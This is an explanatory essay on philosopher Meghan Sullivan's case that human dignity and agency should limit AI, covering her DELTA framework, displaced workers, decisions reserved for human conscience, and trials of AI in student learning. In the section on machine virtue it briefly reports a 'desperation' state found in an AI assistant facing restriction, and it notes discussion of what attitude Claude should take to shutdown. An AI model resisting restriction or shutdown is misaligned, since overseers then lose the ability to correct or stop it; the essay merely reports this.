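# Meghan Sullivan on human dignity and agency as limits on AI

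## Meghan Sullivan and the grounds she gives for limits on AI

Meghan Sullivan is a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic research university in Indiana, who argues that AI should serve human dignity, moral agency and relationships, not replace them. She is the Wilsey Family College Professor of Philosophy and the founding director of the university's Institute for Ethics and the Common Good. Her earlier books, according to Notre Dame (2025), include *Time Biases* (2018), on the puzzles that the passage of time poses for rational planning, and *The Good Life Method* (2022), which she and Paul Blaschko based on her introductory course, "God and the Good Life". National Catholic Reporter wrote in August 2026 that about half of each first-year class takes the course. In December 2025 Lilly Endowment gave her institute $50.8 million for its work on AI, the largest grant Notre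 Dame has received from a private foundation. On October 16, 2026 the US Conference of Catholic Bishops announced that she would be one of three lay consultants to its new task force on AI and human dignity, as Heinzekehr reported in *Notre Dame faculty member appointed consultant to USCCB task force*.

### The ethical floor and DELTA

Sullivan thinks most discussion of AI ethics stays at what she calls the ethical floor, meaning minimum standards such as safety, privacy and transparency. She accepts these standards but says they are "simply not enough" as AI becomes more powerful. Walton quoted this remark in *Notre Dame to host summit on AI, faith and human flourishing* (2025), ahead of the September 2025 conference. Sullivan thinks an adequate response has to start from the whole person, who is a spiritual, emotional, moral and physical being. Notre Dame's *2025 Summit on AI, Faith, and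 Human Flourishing* (2025) summarises her keynote, which drew on virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with good character traits and how people acquire them by practice.

A social media feed, for example, could protect its users' data, label its advertisements and show nothing dangerous, yet wear down users' ability to concentrate. It would meet the minimum standards, but a virtue ethicist would object to it. Minimum standards do have the advantage that people who disagree about what makes a life good can still agree on privacy, and a regulator can check for it.

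Sullivan's richer standard is DELTA, a framework that she launched at the conference. Her institute built it on more than 140 interviews with technologists, ethicists, Christian leaders, journalists and policymakers, as she explained in the student newspaper in *We cannot sit back to AI*. The name stands for five principles, which DELTA's own newsletter defines roughly as follows:

- Dignity: every person is valuable just for being human, however clever, rich or productive they are.
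- Embodiment: people are physical, social and vulnerable, and they live through their bodies and within communities.
- Love: people should care for others unconditionally, in relationships where both sides give and receive.
- Transcendence: some things, such as beauty and awe, come freely, and technology cannot optimise them or turn them into money.
- Agency: a good life takes freedom, focus and the ability to make moral choices.

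Her case for limits rests mainly on dignity and agency. Under the dignity principle, anyone who uses AI to gain scale, speed or efficiency should ask how it affects individuals in each case. Notre Dame's *What is DELTA?* also applies the principle to how companies design AI and how governments regulate it, and lists workers, learners, patients and users as the people to protect.

In *We don't have to allow AI to do everything for us* (2026), Sullivan argues that agency starts from attention, which people need to develop morally and which companies have made money by capturing online for twenty years. Agentic AI, which takes actions and makes choices on a user's behalf, adds to this pressure because it can take over the decisions themselves. She does not want people to refuse all such help, and she happily lets AI suggest a recipe from whatever is in her refrigerator. She asks users to consider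 what kind of person they want to become when deciding what to delegate, since making some choices the slow way is how they exercise a conscience. She asks more of society, which should identify the decisions that only a human conscience ought to make, protect them, and bring up a generation willing to take responsibility for them.

### The argument from the image of God

Sullivan's case for dignity is the most openly theological part of her thinking, and the part that she most often puts first. It was the main theme that she and others pressed when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, invited 15 Christian scholars to its headquarters, according to On Faith Canada's *Faith groups don’t have an option to sit this one out* (2026). When she walked Cardinal Christophe Pierre, then the Vatican's ambassador to the United States, through DELTA, he told her that dignity was all she needed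 and that she could drop the other four letters. She tells that story in In Trust's *How to be human in an age of AI*, where she also gives the argument at its fullest. Set out in steps, with the fourth left implicit in her own version, it runs:

1. God made human beings in his own image and likeness.
2. Every human being therefore has a worth that nobody has to earn.
3. That worth does not depend on what a person can do, whether solving mathematics problems quickly or being productive at work.
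4. Software can outdo people only at things they do.
5. Software that outperforms people therefore takes none of their worth away.

Sullivan argues against the common belief that reasoning and creativity are what make humans special. In Notre Dame Stories' *A human-centered framework for AI ethics*, she described this as a lazy assumption of the last century and said that large models have undermined it by solving problems faster than people can and creating things that astonish them.

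A machine that reasons well shows that reasoning does not make humans unique, but someone could still base worth on reasoning and conclude that the machine has worth too. Abilities also vary among humans. Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities have fewer of them, and hardly anyone thinks that these people matter less. This is a better reason for rejecting ability as the basis of dignity, and it is much older than AI. Sullivan comes close to it when she talks about a photo of her niece, then about to turn four, sticking out her tongue. She sees in the child "the image of God that's silly and lovable", which has nothing to do with performance.

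So far the argument reassures people without limiting anything. Sullivan argues for a limit in the column *Dignity* (2025), where she opposes the optimization paradigm, her name for judging a change by its total benefit. If every person has this worth, she argues, then nobody is dispensable, and a gain to the economy as a whole does not settle what a company or a government owes to those who lose by it. She derives an obligation to the worker from dignity, but this does not forbid automation, since a person can be irreplaceable even when a machine takes over their task.

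### *Magnifica Humanitas* and the essay on consciousness

Sullivan's position gained support from Pope Leo XIV in May 2026, when he issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on protecting the human person in the time of AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's announcement of May 25, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the pope had signed it on May 15, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour in the industrial age.

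In DELTA's *AI Gets Religion*, Sullivan finds three main themes in Leo's text. The first, as she understands him, is that AI's deepest challenge is forcing people to ask what makes human beings special. His answer is that they matter for who they are and never for what they can do. Second, he criticises a "technocratic" habit of mind that treats every decision as a chance for more efficiency, control or profit, and he proposes love and solidarity as the measure of progress. The third theme is his practical guidance for different audiences. He wants political leaders to look past the contest between the United States and China to the billions of other people whom AI affects. He wants companies to support workers through retraining and answer for how they treat them, and schools to offer shared time for learning and relationships that students can trust. These are standards for judging how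 people build and use AI, and Sullivan does not use them to argue against having it.

She emphasises vulnerability in this reading. In the passage she quotes, however, Leo writes that the experience of limits lets people *recognise* dignity. He is describing how people come to see each other's worth, the source of which, for him, is still God.

Six months later the Jesuit magazine *America* published Sullivan's *Dignity vs. consciousness* (2026). The title contrasts dignity with consciousness, the property people usually dispute when they ask whether a machine could matter morally. According to the summary published with the essay, she argues that human minds not only process information but also grasp truth, goodness and beauty, which exist objectively. A year earlier, her column *Transcendence* (2025) had already treated truth and beauty as gifts of God, independent of anything people make.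 She also told In Trust that AI "has no concern for the truth" and that only a human mind can grasp transcendent truths.

Basing dignity on the grasp of truth is in tension with the argument from the image of God. Grasping truth looks like another ability that some people have more of than others, so dignity would again depend on ability. The natural solution is to separate the kind of being someone is from how well they perform. Sullivan seems to do this in her reading of the encyclical, where she describes a human being as someone with "an intellect oriented toward truth", which an infant has before using it. Thomas Aquinas argued similarly in the thirteenth century, when he placed the image of God in humanity's intellectual nature and held that everyone shares it. This makes her view consistent, but the claim that software processes information without grasping anything is a claim about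 minds and still needs its own argument. AI's lack of concern for truth would not prove that claim, since a system might care nothing for the truth and still understand it.

### Without the religious premise

Sullivan wants DELTA to reflect the depth of the Christian tradition and still be "accessible to people of all faiths", as she put it in Walton's announcement. The newsletter offers it to anyone. Readers of other faiths or none can understand the five principles and use them to ask better questions about a product, but it is less clear whether they have a reason to believe DELTA's claims about dignity.

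Two of the framework's statements differ on why people have worth. In Notre Dame's version, people have inherent worth "because they are made in the image of God", while in the DELTA newsletter they are valuable "just because they are human". A non-believer can accept the newsletter's version, but only because it leaves out the religious reason.

Without God, the argument no longer supports the claim that worth is unearned. The final reassurance, however, needs only the assumption that a person's worth does not depend on how they compare with others. If worth comes from being able to make moral choices, for example, a machine that chose better would not lower a person's worth any more than a wiser neighbour does. The religious premise supports the stronger claims that every human being has this worth, including those with few abilities, and that no machine could have it.

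The best-known secular substitute comes from Immanuel Kant, who based dignity on rational nature and moral autonomy, the capacity to give moral rules to oneself. Anyone with that capacity is an end in themselves, and others may never treat them merely as a means. *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics* draws its basic principles for the field from a broadly Kantian theory of dignity. Kant's account suits Sullivan's agency principle very well, but it again ties worth to a capacity. John-Stewart Gordon and Kęstutis Mosakas argue that an AI with the right properties could therefore have Kantian dignity, as Rueda, Ausín and colleagues note in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (2025).

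Sullivan has a less religious version of her own. In a video for Big Think, she presents the "love ethic", the rule that people should love their neighbours as intensely as themselves, and says that dignity must rest on something "even more fundamental" than logic or productivity. She does not say in the video what that is. A secular reader could base dignity on vulnerability, since people can suffer, lose what they love, and die. This would protect every human being, including infants and disabled adults, but it would not set humans apart, because many animals are vulnerable too.

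Agency depends the least on Sullivan's religious premise. An atheist can believe that moral responsibility takes practice and that some decisions require a person who will answer for them. Transcendence depends on the premise in part, because many non-believers think that truth is objective, while the idea of beauty as a gift seems to require a giver. A secular reader can therefore accept most of Sullivan's practical advice, but will struggle to show both that all humans have equal worth and that machines cannot have that worth even in principle.

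### Whether dignity is too vague to guide decisions

Some critics set aside the question of what grounds dignity and object to the word itself. Jon Rueda and twelve co-authors, in the 2025 article that cites Gordon and Mosakas, complain that dignity appears throughout AI policy but is hardly ever defined. The European Union's AI Act uses the term six times without defining it. Writers have appealed to dignity both for and against care robots for old people. Rueda and colleagues argue that the word often stands in for a more specific reason, such as equality, autonomy or the avoidance of harm, and that debate would improve if people gave that reason directly. At worst, they argue, appealing to dignity ends debate, because it stirs strong feelings against a technology without explaining what is wrong with it.

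They also raise a logical difficulty for Sullivan. If dignity is a worth that nothing can take away, how could AI threaten it? Their charitable answer is that people who speak of a violation usually mean that someone treated a person *as if* they had no dignity. Sullivan can accept this, and probably has to, since she concludes that no machine can reduce anyone's worth. In her view, AI can still make it easier for employers, armies or companies to ignore that worth.

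Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, answered the article in April 2025, five months before DELTA existed. In *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?* he accepts that the concept is complex but denies that this makes it useless, since people can define it and add qualifiers. He argues that its Western and Christian origin does not count against it either, because "artificial intelligence" and "ethics" are also Western terms. Dignity is also politically useful, he adds, because it has underpinned human rights law since the Second World War. That law is meant to prevent atrocities, and he says critics who enjoy the rights it protects are relying on the idea they attack.

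Green overstates the disagreement when he accuses his opponents of wanting to banish the word "dignity". They object to *unspecific* uses and accept that legitimate ones exist, which is close to his own advice to define it. His political defence of the word is strong where it applies, because a treaty that declares everyone's equal dignity can protect people who would never agree on why they have it. That defence is less useful to a hospital or school assessing a particular product.

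Sullivan does part of what Green asks by specifying that she means inherent, equal and unearned dignity. This settles who has dignity, but the dispute over care robots is about what respect for an old person's dignity requires when a machine would let them bathe without help but might also mean that fewer people visit. Both sides can accept Sullivan's definition and still disagree. To decide between them, she needs the more concrete reasons that Rueda and colleagues ask for. In DELTA, those reasons have to come from what the other four letters stand for, which the cardinal was ready to drop.

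## Deciding which judgments and jobs to hand to AI

### What society owes to displaced workers

Sullivan's column on dignity appeared in November 2025, amid large layoffs. Amazon had just announced plans to cut 14,000 administrative and management jobs, and Salesforce had cut 4,000 customer service jobs the month before. Sullivan told students that finding a meaningful job after graduation might not be easy, and that society first had to decide what vision of a good society would guide it through the change. One candidate is the optimization paradigm, which accepts that some people will lose as long as more people win and total value grows. She says plenty of people in industry, and even plenty of ethicists, think this is the best approach.

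Her dignity-based alternative is that "we owe something" to the workers whom the AI economy burdens or displaces, and that their interests should shape what the public expects of employers and what regulations the government adopts.

An invented example (not Sullivan's) shows how the two views differ. Suppose a company automates its customer service. Its 100,000 customers save $100 each, or $10 million in all, and 100 workers lose their jobs, which costs them $50,000 each, or $5 million in all. Judged by the total, the company should go ahead, because the net gain is $5 million. Compensating the workers would not change that verdict, because moving money from customers to workers leaves the total unchanged. For Sullivan, the workers have a claim that the net gain does not cancel. The customers could compensate them in full and still save $50 each.

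But her principle does not settle whether the layoffs are wrong. It might permit them if the workers receive the $5 million, or it might require retraining, a slower transition or keeping some of the jobs. It also leaves open who should pay. In the example the savings went to the customers, so the company may have no gain to share, and the government would have to tax someone to compensate the workers.

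Defenders of optimization can also improve on the version Sullivan describes by adding up well-being instead of dollars. Losing $50,000 can cost a family its home, while most people would hardly notice an extra $100, so defenders who counted well-being might oppose the layoffs or insist on compensation. They would still disagree with Sullivan wherever the total gain was big enough. In a mid-2026 essay for Commonweal, she objects to people in Silicon Valley and think tanks who seem happy to tolerate the "short-term immiseration of some workers" in return for explosive economic growth.

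### Meaningful work

Compensating people for all the income they lose to AI might not be enough. Sullivan argues in the column that everyone needs to contribute to projects bigger than themselves, by making things and improving society, and that people do this through work. She points to the opening of Genesis, where God sets Adam and Eve to till the land, and to Jesus's trade as a carpenter. Some technologists look forward to an economy in which AI does the work and people do something else. She thinks it would be "a terrible, dangerous thing" if people in such a society had no access to meaningful work.

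In Commonweal, she adds that AI can not only put people out of work but also change their jobs so that they have to behave more like machines. She cites Leo XIII's principle that work exists for human flourishing, and humans do not exist for the sake of work. By this standard, a company could keep its whole staff and still treat them badly, for example by having software dictate each step of a warehouse worker's day.

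Sullivan describes a need to contribute, and a paid job is only one way to meet it. People also contribute by caring for a parent, coaching a team or running a parish food bank, and many paid jobs offer little meaning. A technologist could reply that a post-work economy would give people more time for these other contributions. Retired people are some evidence for this, since many live well without a job, though usually with a pension and decades of work behind them. Sullivan's position is compatible with this reply, because she asks for "creative, substantive ways" to satisfy the need, not for existing jobs to be preserved. Her argument is strongest against replacing people's wages without considering what they would do all day.

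### Decisions for a human conscience

Sullivan also thinks that people should keep some decisions for themselves even if handing them to AI would put no one out of work. In her column on agency, she says that people should not let AI determine whether a civilian casualty in battle is morally acceptable, and she puts raising a child in the same group. By contrast, she is glad to get a dinner recipe from AI. Much of what technology companies hope to sell falls between these extremes. In her Commonweal essay, she mentions AI products that will book travel, file taxes and manage retirement savings, but she does not say which of these decisions people should keep.

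Sullivan gives her students a harder case on the first day of class, which she described in *What AI Will Never Have*, an episode of the podcast The Weight. They imagine that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announces a "Guru app" that knows everything about them and everyone like them. It can tell them whether to become vegan, or whether a Catholic should become a Methodist. Most say they would not hand such questions over to it. When she asks what is missing, given that the app is accurate, most realise that they want to do some parts of life themselves or with people they love.

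Sullivan does not state a test, but these examples suggest one that could be worded this way: *would something morally important be missing if a machine made the decision and got it right?* For a recipe, nothing important would be missing. A student who changed churches because the app told her to would lack a conviction of her own, even if the app had chosen the right church. If software approved an airstrike that killed a civilian, no person would have judged the death acceptable and taken responsibility for it.

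The test applies to individual decisions rather than whole professions. Software could estimate from drone footage how many people are in a building, but an officer would still have to judge whether the military aim justified killing them. These tasks are hard to separate in practice, because a recommendation to strike already implies that the deaths are acceptable, and an officer with a minute to respond may simply agree. This may be why Sullivan told The Weight that some decisions need more than a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks what the machine proposes. She thinks a machine should never even propose to make some decisions. She admits that working out which ones is difficult and that people do not yet know the answer.

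It is also unclear who should enforce such a limit. In early 2026 Anthropic suggested that it should be able to restrict the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A senior Pentagon official objected that the company was building its own policy preferences into tools the military relied on, according to a Washington Post report republished by Beliefnet (2026). Sullivan's principle requires a human to make the judgment about civilian deaths, but it does not establish that a company may impose that requirement on an elected government.

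### When the machine is more accurate

Reserving decisions for people can lead to deaths if machines make fewer mistakes. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, there were 304 cases, and a panel of 21 American and British doctors correctly diagnosed 19.9% of them.

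The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they were all generalists and had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or specialists. The gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary hospital, and a missed diagnosis isn't always fatal. Even so, the results are strong enough that a hospital would need a very good reason not to use such a system.

Sullivan does not have to keep AI out of medical diagnosis. Which disease a patient has is a question of fact, and under the reconstructed test nothing morally important is missing when a machine identifies the disease correctly. Whether the patient should spend her last months in painful treatment is a moral and personal question, which she and her doctor can answer better once they have the right diagnosis.

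The objection is harder to answer when the machine is better at the moral judgment itself. If software applied the laws of war more reliably than frightened and exhausted soldiers, and so spared civilians, reserving the decision for a human conscience would mean more civilian deaths. The Guru app example doesn't help answer this, because a student who turns down the app's good advice mostly harms herself, whereas the civilians would die because of someone else's exercise of conscience.

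### Susienka's case for a human decision

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that something is lost when AI makes a high-stakes decision, even if human experts would have reached the same one. Her argument concerns judges, doctors and citizens, whose roles give them duties to particular people. A judge who sends someone to prison for life owes that person "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are due simply as human moral agents. Susienka argues that to show this respect, a person must understand what the decision means for the defendant's life, endorse the decision and bear its moral weight. A judge who only reads out a program's result does none of this, even when the result is correct.

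Sullivan thinks the people who hand over the decision lose something too. A judge who has to apply a harsh sentencing law to the person in front of her has to keep considering whether the law is just. If software applies it, fewer people have to consider that, and citizens may gradually stop feeling responsible for their society. Sullivan makes a similar point in Commonweal, where she calls it dehumanizing to deprive people of the chance to develop and exercise a conscience.

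Having a person sign off on the decision might not solve the problem. Susienka doubts that officials would often overrule a system their employer bought to save time. She cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned that such supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

Sullivan's argument shows that judges and doctors owe people more than a correct answer. It does not show how many more wrong answers we should accept to have a human decide, because she assumes that the human and the machine agree. When they disagree and the machine is usually right, respect for a patient seems to require heeding the machine's answer. A doctor can do that and still bear the moral weight by explaining the diagnosis, finding out what the patient cares about and taking responsibility for the treatment they choose.

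Susienka also makes a weaker supporting point, that people deserve a judgment about their own case and AI gives them only a report about people who resemble them in certain ways. But doctors rely on statistics about similar patients too, and a diagnostic system like Microsoft's works from the details of one patient's case.

Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option available, for instance when the alternative is a long delay. She would also let people have an AI judge if they want one, perhaps because human courts have treated them unfairly. She argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases and wants public deliberation to settle which. Her paper mostly sets autonomous weapons aside, because battlefield decisions are often too fast for a person to step in and because her argument depends on existing relationships, like the one between a doctor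 and a patient. A commander usually has no such relationship with a civilian in the target area. Her reply therefore supports Sullivan better on courts and hospitals than on autonomous weapons, which are Sullivan's own example.

### Whether a machine could be virtuous

Susienka also assumes that AI cannot take moral responsibility, on the grounds that it lacks self-consciousness, emotion and a share in human vulnerability. Anthropic, however, says in the constitution it wrote to guide Claude's behaviour that it wants Claude to be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent", as quoted in the Prindle Institute's *Three Moral Puzzles in Claude’s Constitution*.

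Sullivan's views give two reasons to doubt that a machine could be virtuous. First, human virtues belong to creatures who can be hurt and who depend on one another, and it is hard to call something brave if it has nothing to lose. Second, she holds in her essay on consciousness that human minds grasp goodness as well as process information. If software only processes information, it could do the right thing without recognizing that it was right. She also told The Weight that embodied, loving minds are capable of kinds of thinking that AI will never manage, though she was not discussing virtue there.

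Other Catholic thinkers have argued directly against the idea that machines can be virtuous. Mares's *Can AI be a tool for virtue?* reports on a March 2026 conference in Rome where the Dominican Alejandro Crosthwaite said that "virtue is not correct output". He argued that a language model predicts words from statistical patterns, has no will, and neither deliberates nor aims at the good. Father Jean Gové, who coordinates a Vatican research group on AI, complained that Anthropic's document never defines the good or ranks one good above another, though he hoped it would make Claude "a safer tool".

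Gové's complaint is easier to answer, since many kind people could not define kindness. Crosthwaite's conclusion may be right, but his description of how a model works does not prove it. A brain can be accurately described as cells passing signals to one another, but that does not show that people never deliberate. Aristotle thought that a virtuous person acts from a stable character, knows what they are doing and chooses the act for its own sake. Training may well give a model stable dispositions, but it is disputed whether the model also knows and chooses in Aristotle's sense, and watching it behave well cannot settle that. Anthropic's researchers have reported "functional emotions" in systems like Claude, including a state of "desperation" that became active in one experiment when an AI assistant faced restriction. That makes it less safe to assume that AI has no emotions, but a state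 can influence behaviour without anyone feeling it.

A virtuous machine would still not be entitled to make every decision. Susienka notes that even an AI able to bear moral weight would lack the obligations that people have to one another. Similarly, a wise and fair stranger has no authority to sentence a defendant in court. Sullivan could therefore be right to reserve some decisions for people even if she is wrong about machine virtue.

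### Anthropic's meeting with Christian leaders

Sullivan was able to discuss such questions with Claude's developers at the Anthropic meeting where she and others pressed the theme of dignity. The meeting took place on the afternoon of March 30 and all day on March 31, 2026, according to a participant's account published by AI and Faith, a group that advises technology companies on ethics. Beliefnet reported that those present discussed how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or at risk of self-harm, what attitude it should take to being shut down, and whether it could be a "child of God". One participant said that some staff did not want to rule out that they were creating a being to whom they owed moral duties, while others found that way of thinking unhelpful.

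The visit changed Sullivan's mind about how companies should design chatbots. She told The Weight that she had arrived wishing AI companies would delete their products' personalities and make them more like library card catalogues. The engineers asked her whether anyone could remove personality from a system built from human language, and whether people would use a cold, clinical product more safely. She came away thinking her answers had been far too simple.

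Some of the Christians who attended at first wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and allies of President Trump had accused it of lobbying for excessive regulation. All four participants who spoke to the Washington Post came away believing that the company sincerely wanted help. Sullivan said that a year earlier she would not have said Anthropic cared about religious ethics, but that this had changed. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Brian Patrick Green, who had also attended, rejected the charge of "ethics washing", or borrowing religion's moral seriousness to improve a company's reputation. He said that religious thinkers would quickly have noticed any insincerity.

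A company can mean well and still do what its business rewards, so sincerity does not fully answer the criticism. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told Scientific American that judging such companies' actions and the incentives behind them may make more sense than asking whether they mean what they say. Green recalled that people at his session were unsure what to do with the advice once they had it.

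The Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, argues in an essay that Anthropic has worked out in detail how to shape Claude's character but has no comparable account of how Claude shapes its users. When the essay's author asked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark whether Claude leaves users better able to think without it, he said the company had not measured this. For anyone who values agency as Sullivan does, measuring it would provide better evidence than the participants' impressions.

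In April 2026 Sullivan told NPR that politicians and powerful corporate leaders benefit when people feel they have no choice. According to Michigan Public's *The philosopher trying to teach ethics to AI developers* (2026), she said that people always have some choice, even if it is a hard one, and urged them to use their votes and to decide which companies get their money and data. This is good advice for someone deciding whether to subscribe to a chatbot, but a defendant cannot choose another judge, and a patient may not know what software her hospital has bought. They depend on courts, hospitals and legislators to reserve the decisions that matter for people. The civilian in Sullivan's example usually cannot vote in the country whose army is deciding whether to strike.

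## Deciding when students should use AI

In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sullivan was working on the syllabus for "God and the Good Life" when her younger brother told her that she couldn't teach the course anymore. He typed in one of her assignments, and seconds later ChatGPT produced a thoughtful reflection in perfect grammar. He then had it rewrite the piece in the voice of a first-year student and add a spelling error. Sullivan tells this story in DELTA's newsletter. She told National Catholic Reporter that she remembered thinking the app could have written her dissertation with a little editing.

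She does not say in either account how she changed the course. Paul Blaschko, who created it with her, describes an experiment in *Will We Ever Learn?*, an essay for Notre Dame Magazine. He lets students revise an assignment, sometimes many times, and gives them full credit once it meets the standard. He thinks that 80 to 90% of higher education's current problems, including many that people associate with AI, come from broken systems of evaluation such as grading. He suggests that students who get AI to write a flawless paper may be responding rationally, because universities have long rewarded such papers.

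### The argument from effort

Even with better grading, students need a reason to write an essay that a machine could write for them. Sullivan argues in her column on agency that the work changes the person who does it. You don't get stronger by sending a friend to the gym in your place, and a student builds her capacity for attention by struggling with a calculus problem herself. Sullivan considers that capacity the starting point of agency.

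Sullivan supports her view with the work of the French philosopher Simone Weil, who probably wrote *Reflections on the Right Use of School Studies* in April 1942 to help Catholic students. Weil argues that prayer consists of attention turned towards God, and that school exercises train a lower kind of attention that students can draw on when they pray. She considers this almost the only real purpose of study, so it matters little whether students have a talent for geometry or find the solution. Someone who spends an hour on a problem without solving it has still made progress, and may one day see more beauty in a line of the playwright Racine as a result. The same attention makes people better at loving their neighbours, since those who suffer need someone able to ask them, "What are you going through?"

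Weil sets two conditions that the gym analogy leaves out. Students must work to develop their attention, not to earn marks, and they must look closely at their mistakes and their tutor's corrections. Lifting weights builds muscle whatever the lifter's motive, but Weil would not expect labouring over Aristotle to develop the attention of a student who only wants an A.

Weil also warns against confusing attention with muscular effort. She observes that pupils who are told to pay attention frown and hold their breath, and two minutes later can't say what they were attending to. She thinks tiredness has nothing to do with work, and that the mind grows only when it takes joy in learning. This fits awkwardly with the end of Sullivan's column, which urges students to "choose hard", a motto of Notre Dame's football coach. Weil's essay offers a better objection to AI summaries. She blames bad translations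 and mistakes in geometry on seizing an idea too quickly, before the mind has been open to the truth, and a summary gives students a finished idea before they have looked at the text.

Weil's claim that attention carries over from one subject to the rest of life is harder to assess. Her example is the Curé of Ars, a nineteenth-century French priest who struggled for years to learn Latin and later became famous for his insight into the people who confessed to him. He might have had that insight without studying Latin. Weil says that people have to believe in such benefits before they can experience them, which will not persuade a sceptical student.

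### Dinner and Aristotle

Sullivan is happy to get a dinner recipe from AI, but she objects to students having it summarize Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* for a class assignment. AI saves time in both cases and may do both jobs well. The difference is whether the point of the task is the product or the change in the person who does it. Someone who asks for a recipe usually just wants dinner, while a professor assigns the *Ethics* because she wants her students to become able to follow a long and difficult argument.

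The answer depends on the person's purpose as well as the task. A trainee chef learning to improvise should probably invent the recipe herself, while a scholar who knows the *Ethics* well loses little by using a summary to find a passage. A university therefore can't use this question to make a fixed list of forbidden tasks.

Students and professors may also disagree about the purpose of coursework. Blaschko recalls a first-year student who enjoyed "God and the Good Life" and thought its expectations were fair, but told him that attending classes was his lowest priority. If a student takes a course only for the credential, the essay is just a product to him. Sullivan would have to say that he has misunderstood what college is for. She argues for her own view in *What Is the University For?*, an essay for the magazine Comment. She writes that one of a university's two traditional functions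 is formation, in which young people live among their peers and develop virtues. A student who pastes a prompt into a chatbot and gets back "a tidy summary" gives up the struggle to understand the text and the chance to puzzle through it with classmates.

An AI tutor that gives hints but withholds answers is a harder case. A student using it for calculus still has to work out the solution, so it seems acceptable if the point is to learn calculus. Weil valued a tutor's corrections, and software can provide them at any hour. But if the point is also to learn to persevere, a hint after thirty seconds takes away the chance to practise persevering. The student would keep more of that chance if the tutor first asked what they had tried. Neither version replaces working with classmates, so a professor who shares Sullivan's concerns might allow the tutor and still require study groups.

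### What the trials found

Sullivan's argument depends partly on the factual claim that students who let AI do the work develop less ability of their own. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in a journal in 2025). According to an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, they ran four 90-minute maths sessions at a school in Turkey in fall 2023. Teachers reviewed a topic, students practised on problems, and then everyone took an exam without help.

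The researchers assigned some classes to practise with only their books and notes. Others used either an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 or a GPT-4 tutor that had the solutions but gave only hints. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On the exam, however, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, or roughly 27 points out of 100 instead of 32. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those without AI, so the hints prevented the harm but did not improve learning.

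Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues got a more favourable result in a Harvard physics course that same fall. Their 194 students had one active group lesson in class and another lesson at home with an AI tutor built on OpenAI's GPT. According to the preliminary analysis in Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), students learned about twice as much with the tutor, and their average test score was 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class.

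These results are compatible because the AI replaced different things in each study. In Turkey, a teacher had already explained the topic, and the chatbot replaced the students' own practice. At Harvard, the AI introduced new material and replaced a class. But the Harvard experiment covered only two lessons and does not show how much students remembered months later.

Both experiments used models that are now several years old. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked their chatbot for answers to the practice problems, it got only 51% right. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on high school maths, but that might not help students learn. The researchers concluded that the main problem was students using the chatbot as a crutch, and a more reliable chatbot is more tempting to use that way. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*,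 found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used the more capable ChatGPT-4.

The largest recent trial supports letting instructors decide how students use AI. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in applied science and maths courses. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would get them immediately or wait a term. The tools raised scores on exams without AI by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The estimate is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59), and the trial could not show which designs worked best. Most instructors required students to attempt problems and explain their reasoning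 before receiving answers, which fits Sullivan's argument well.

Ordinary chatbots can help too. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed AI, mostly ChatGPT running GPT-4o, scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. They took both tests without AI. The gains lasted for students who used AI to explain things but faded for those who had it write for them. This comparison is weak evidence, because the students chose how to use AI and probably fewer than ten relied on it mainly to write for them.

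Outside an experiment, students can use AI to finish early. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of data from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. On supervised tests, their odds of getting word problems right fell by 25%, also relative to graph problems. A drop of that size would lower a student's chance of answering correctly from 70% to 64%.

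The researchers could not see which students had used AI, so they cannot prove that it caused the decline. But students did not speed up on word problems when supervised, which is what one would expect if they used AI when unsupervised. Contractor and Reyes, by contrast, found that students with and without AI spent about the same time learning. AI seems to help students who still put in the time and to harm those who use it to avoid the work. Sullivan's analogy of a friend who goes to the gym in your place fits the students who avoid the work, but AI can also help students improve, like a friend who comes along to coach you.

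### What test scores leave out

None of these trials tested Sullivan's larger claim that effort forms character. An exam can show that a student understands Aristotle's account of courage, but not whether she has become braver or more patient. Li and colleagues also tracked engagement, using records such as attendance and completed homework, and found no detectable change. Those records don't show whether students became more attentive in Weil's sense.

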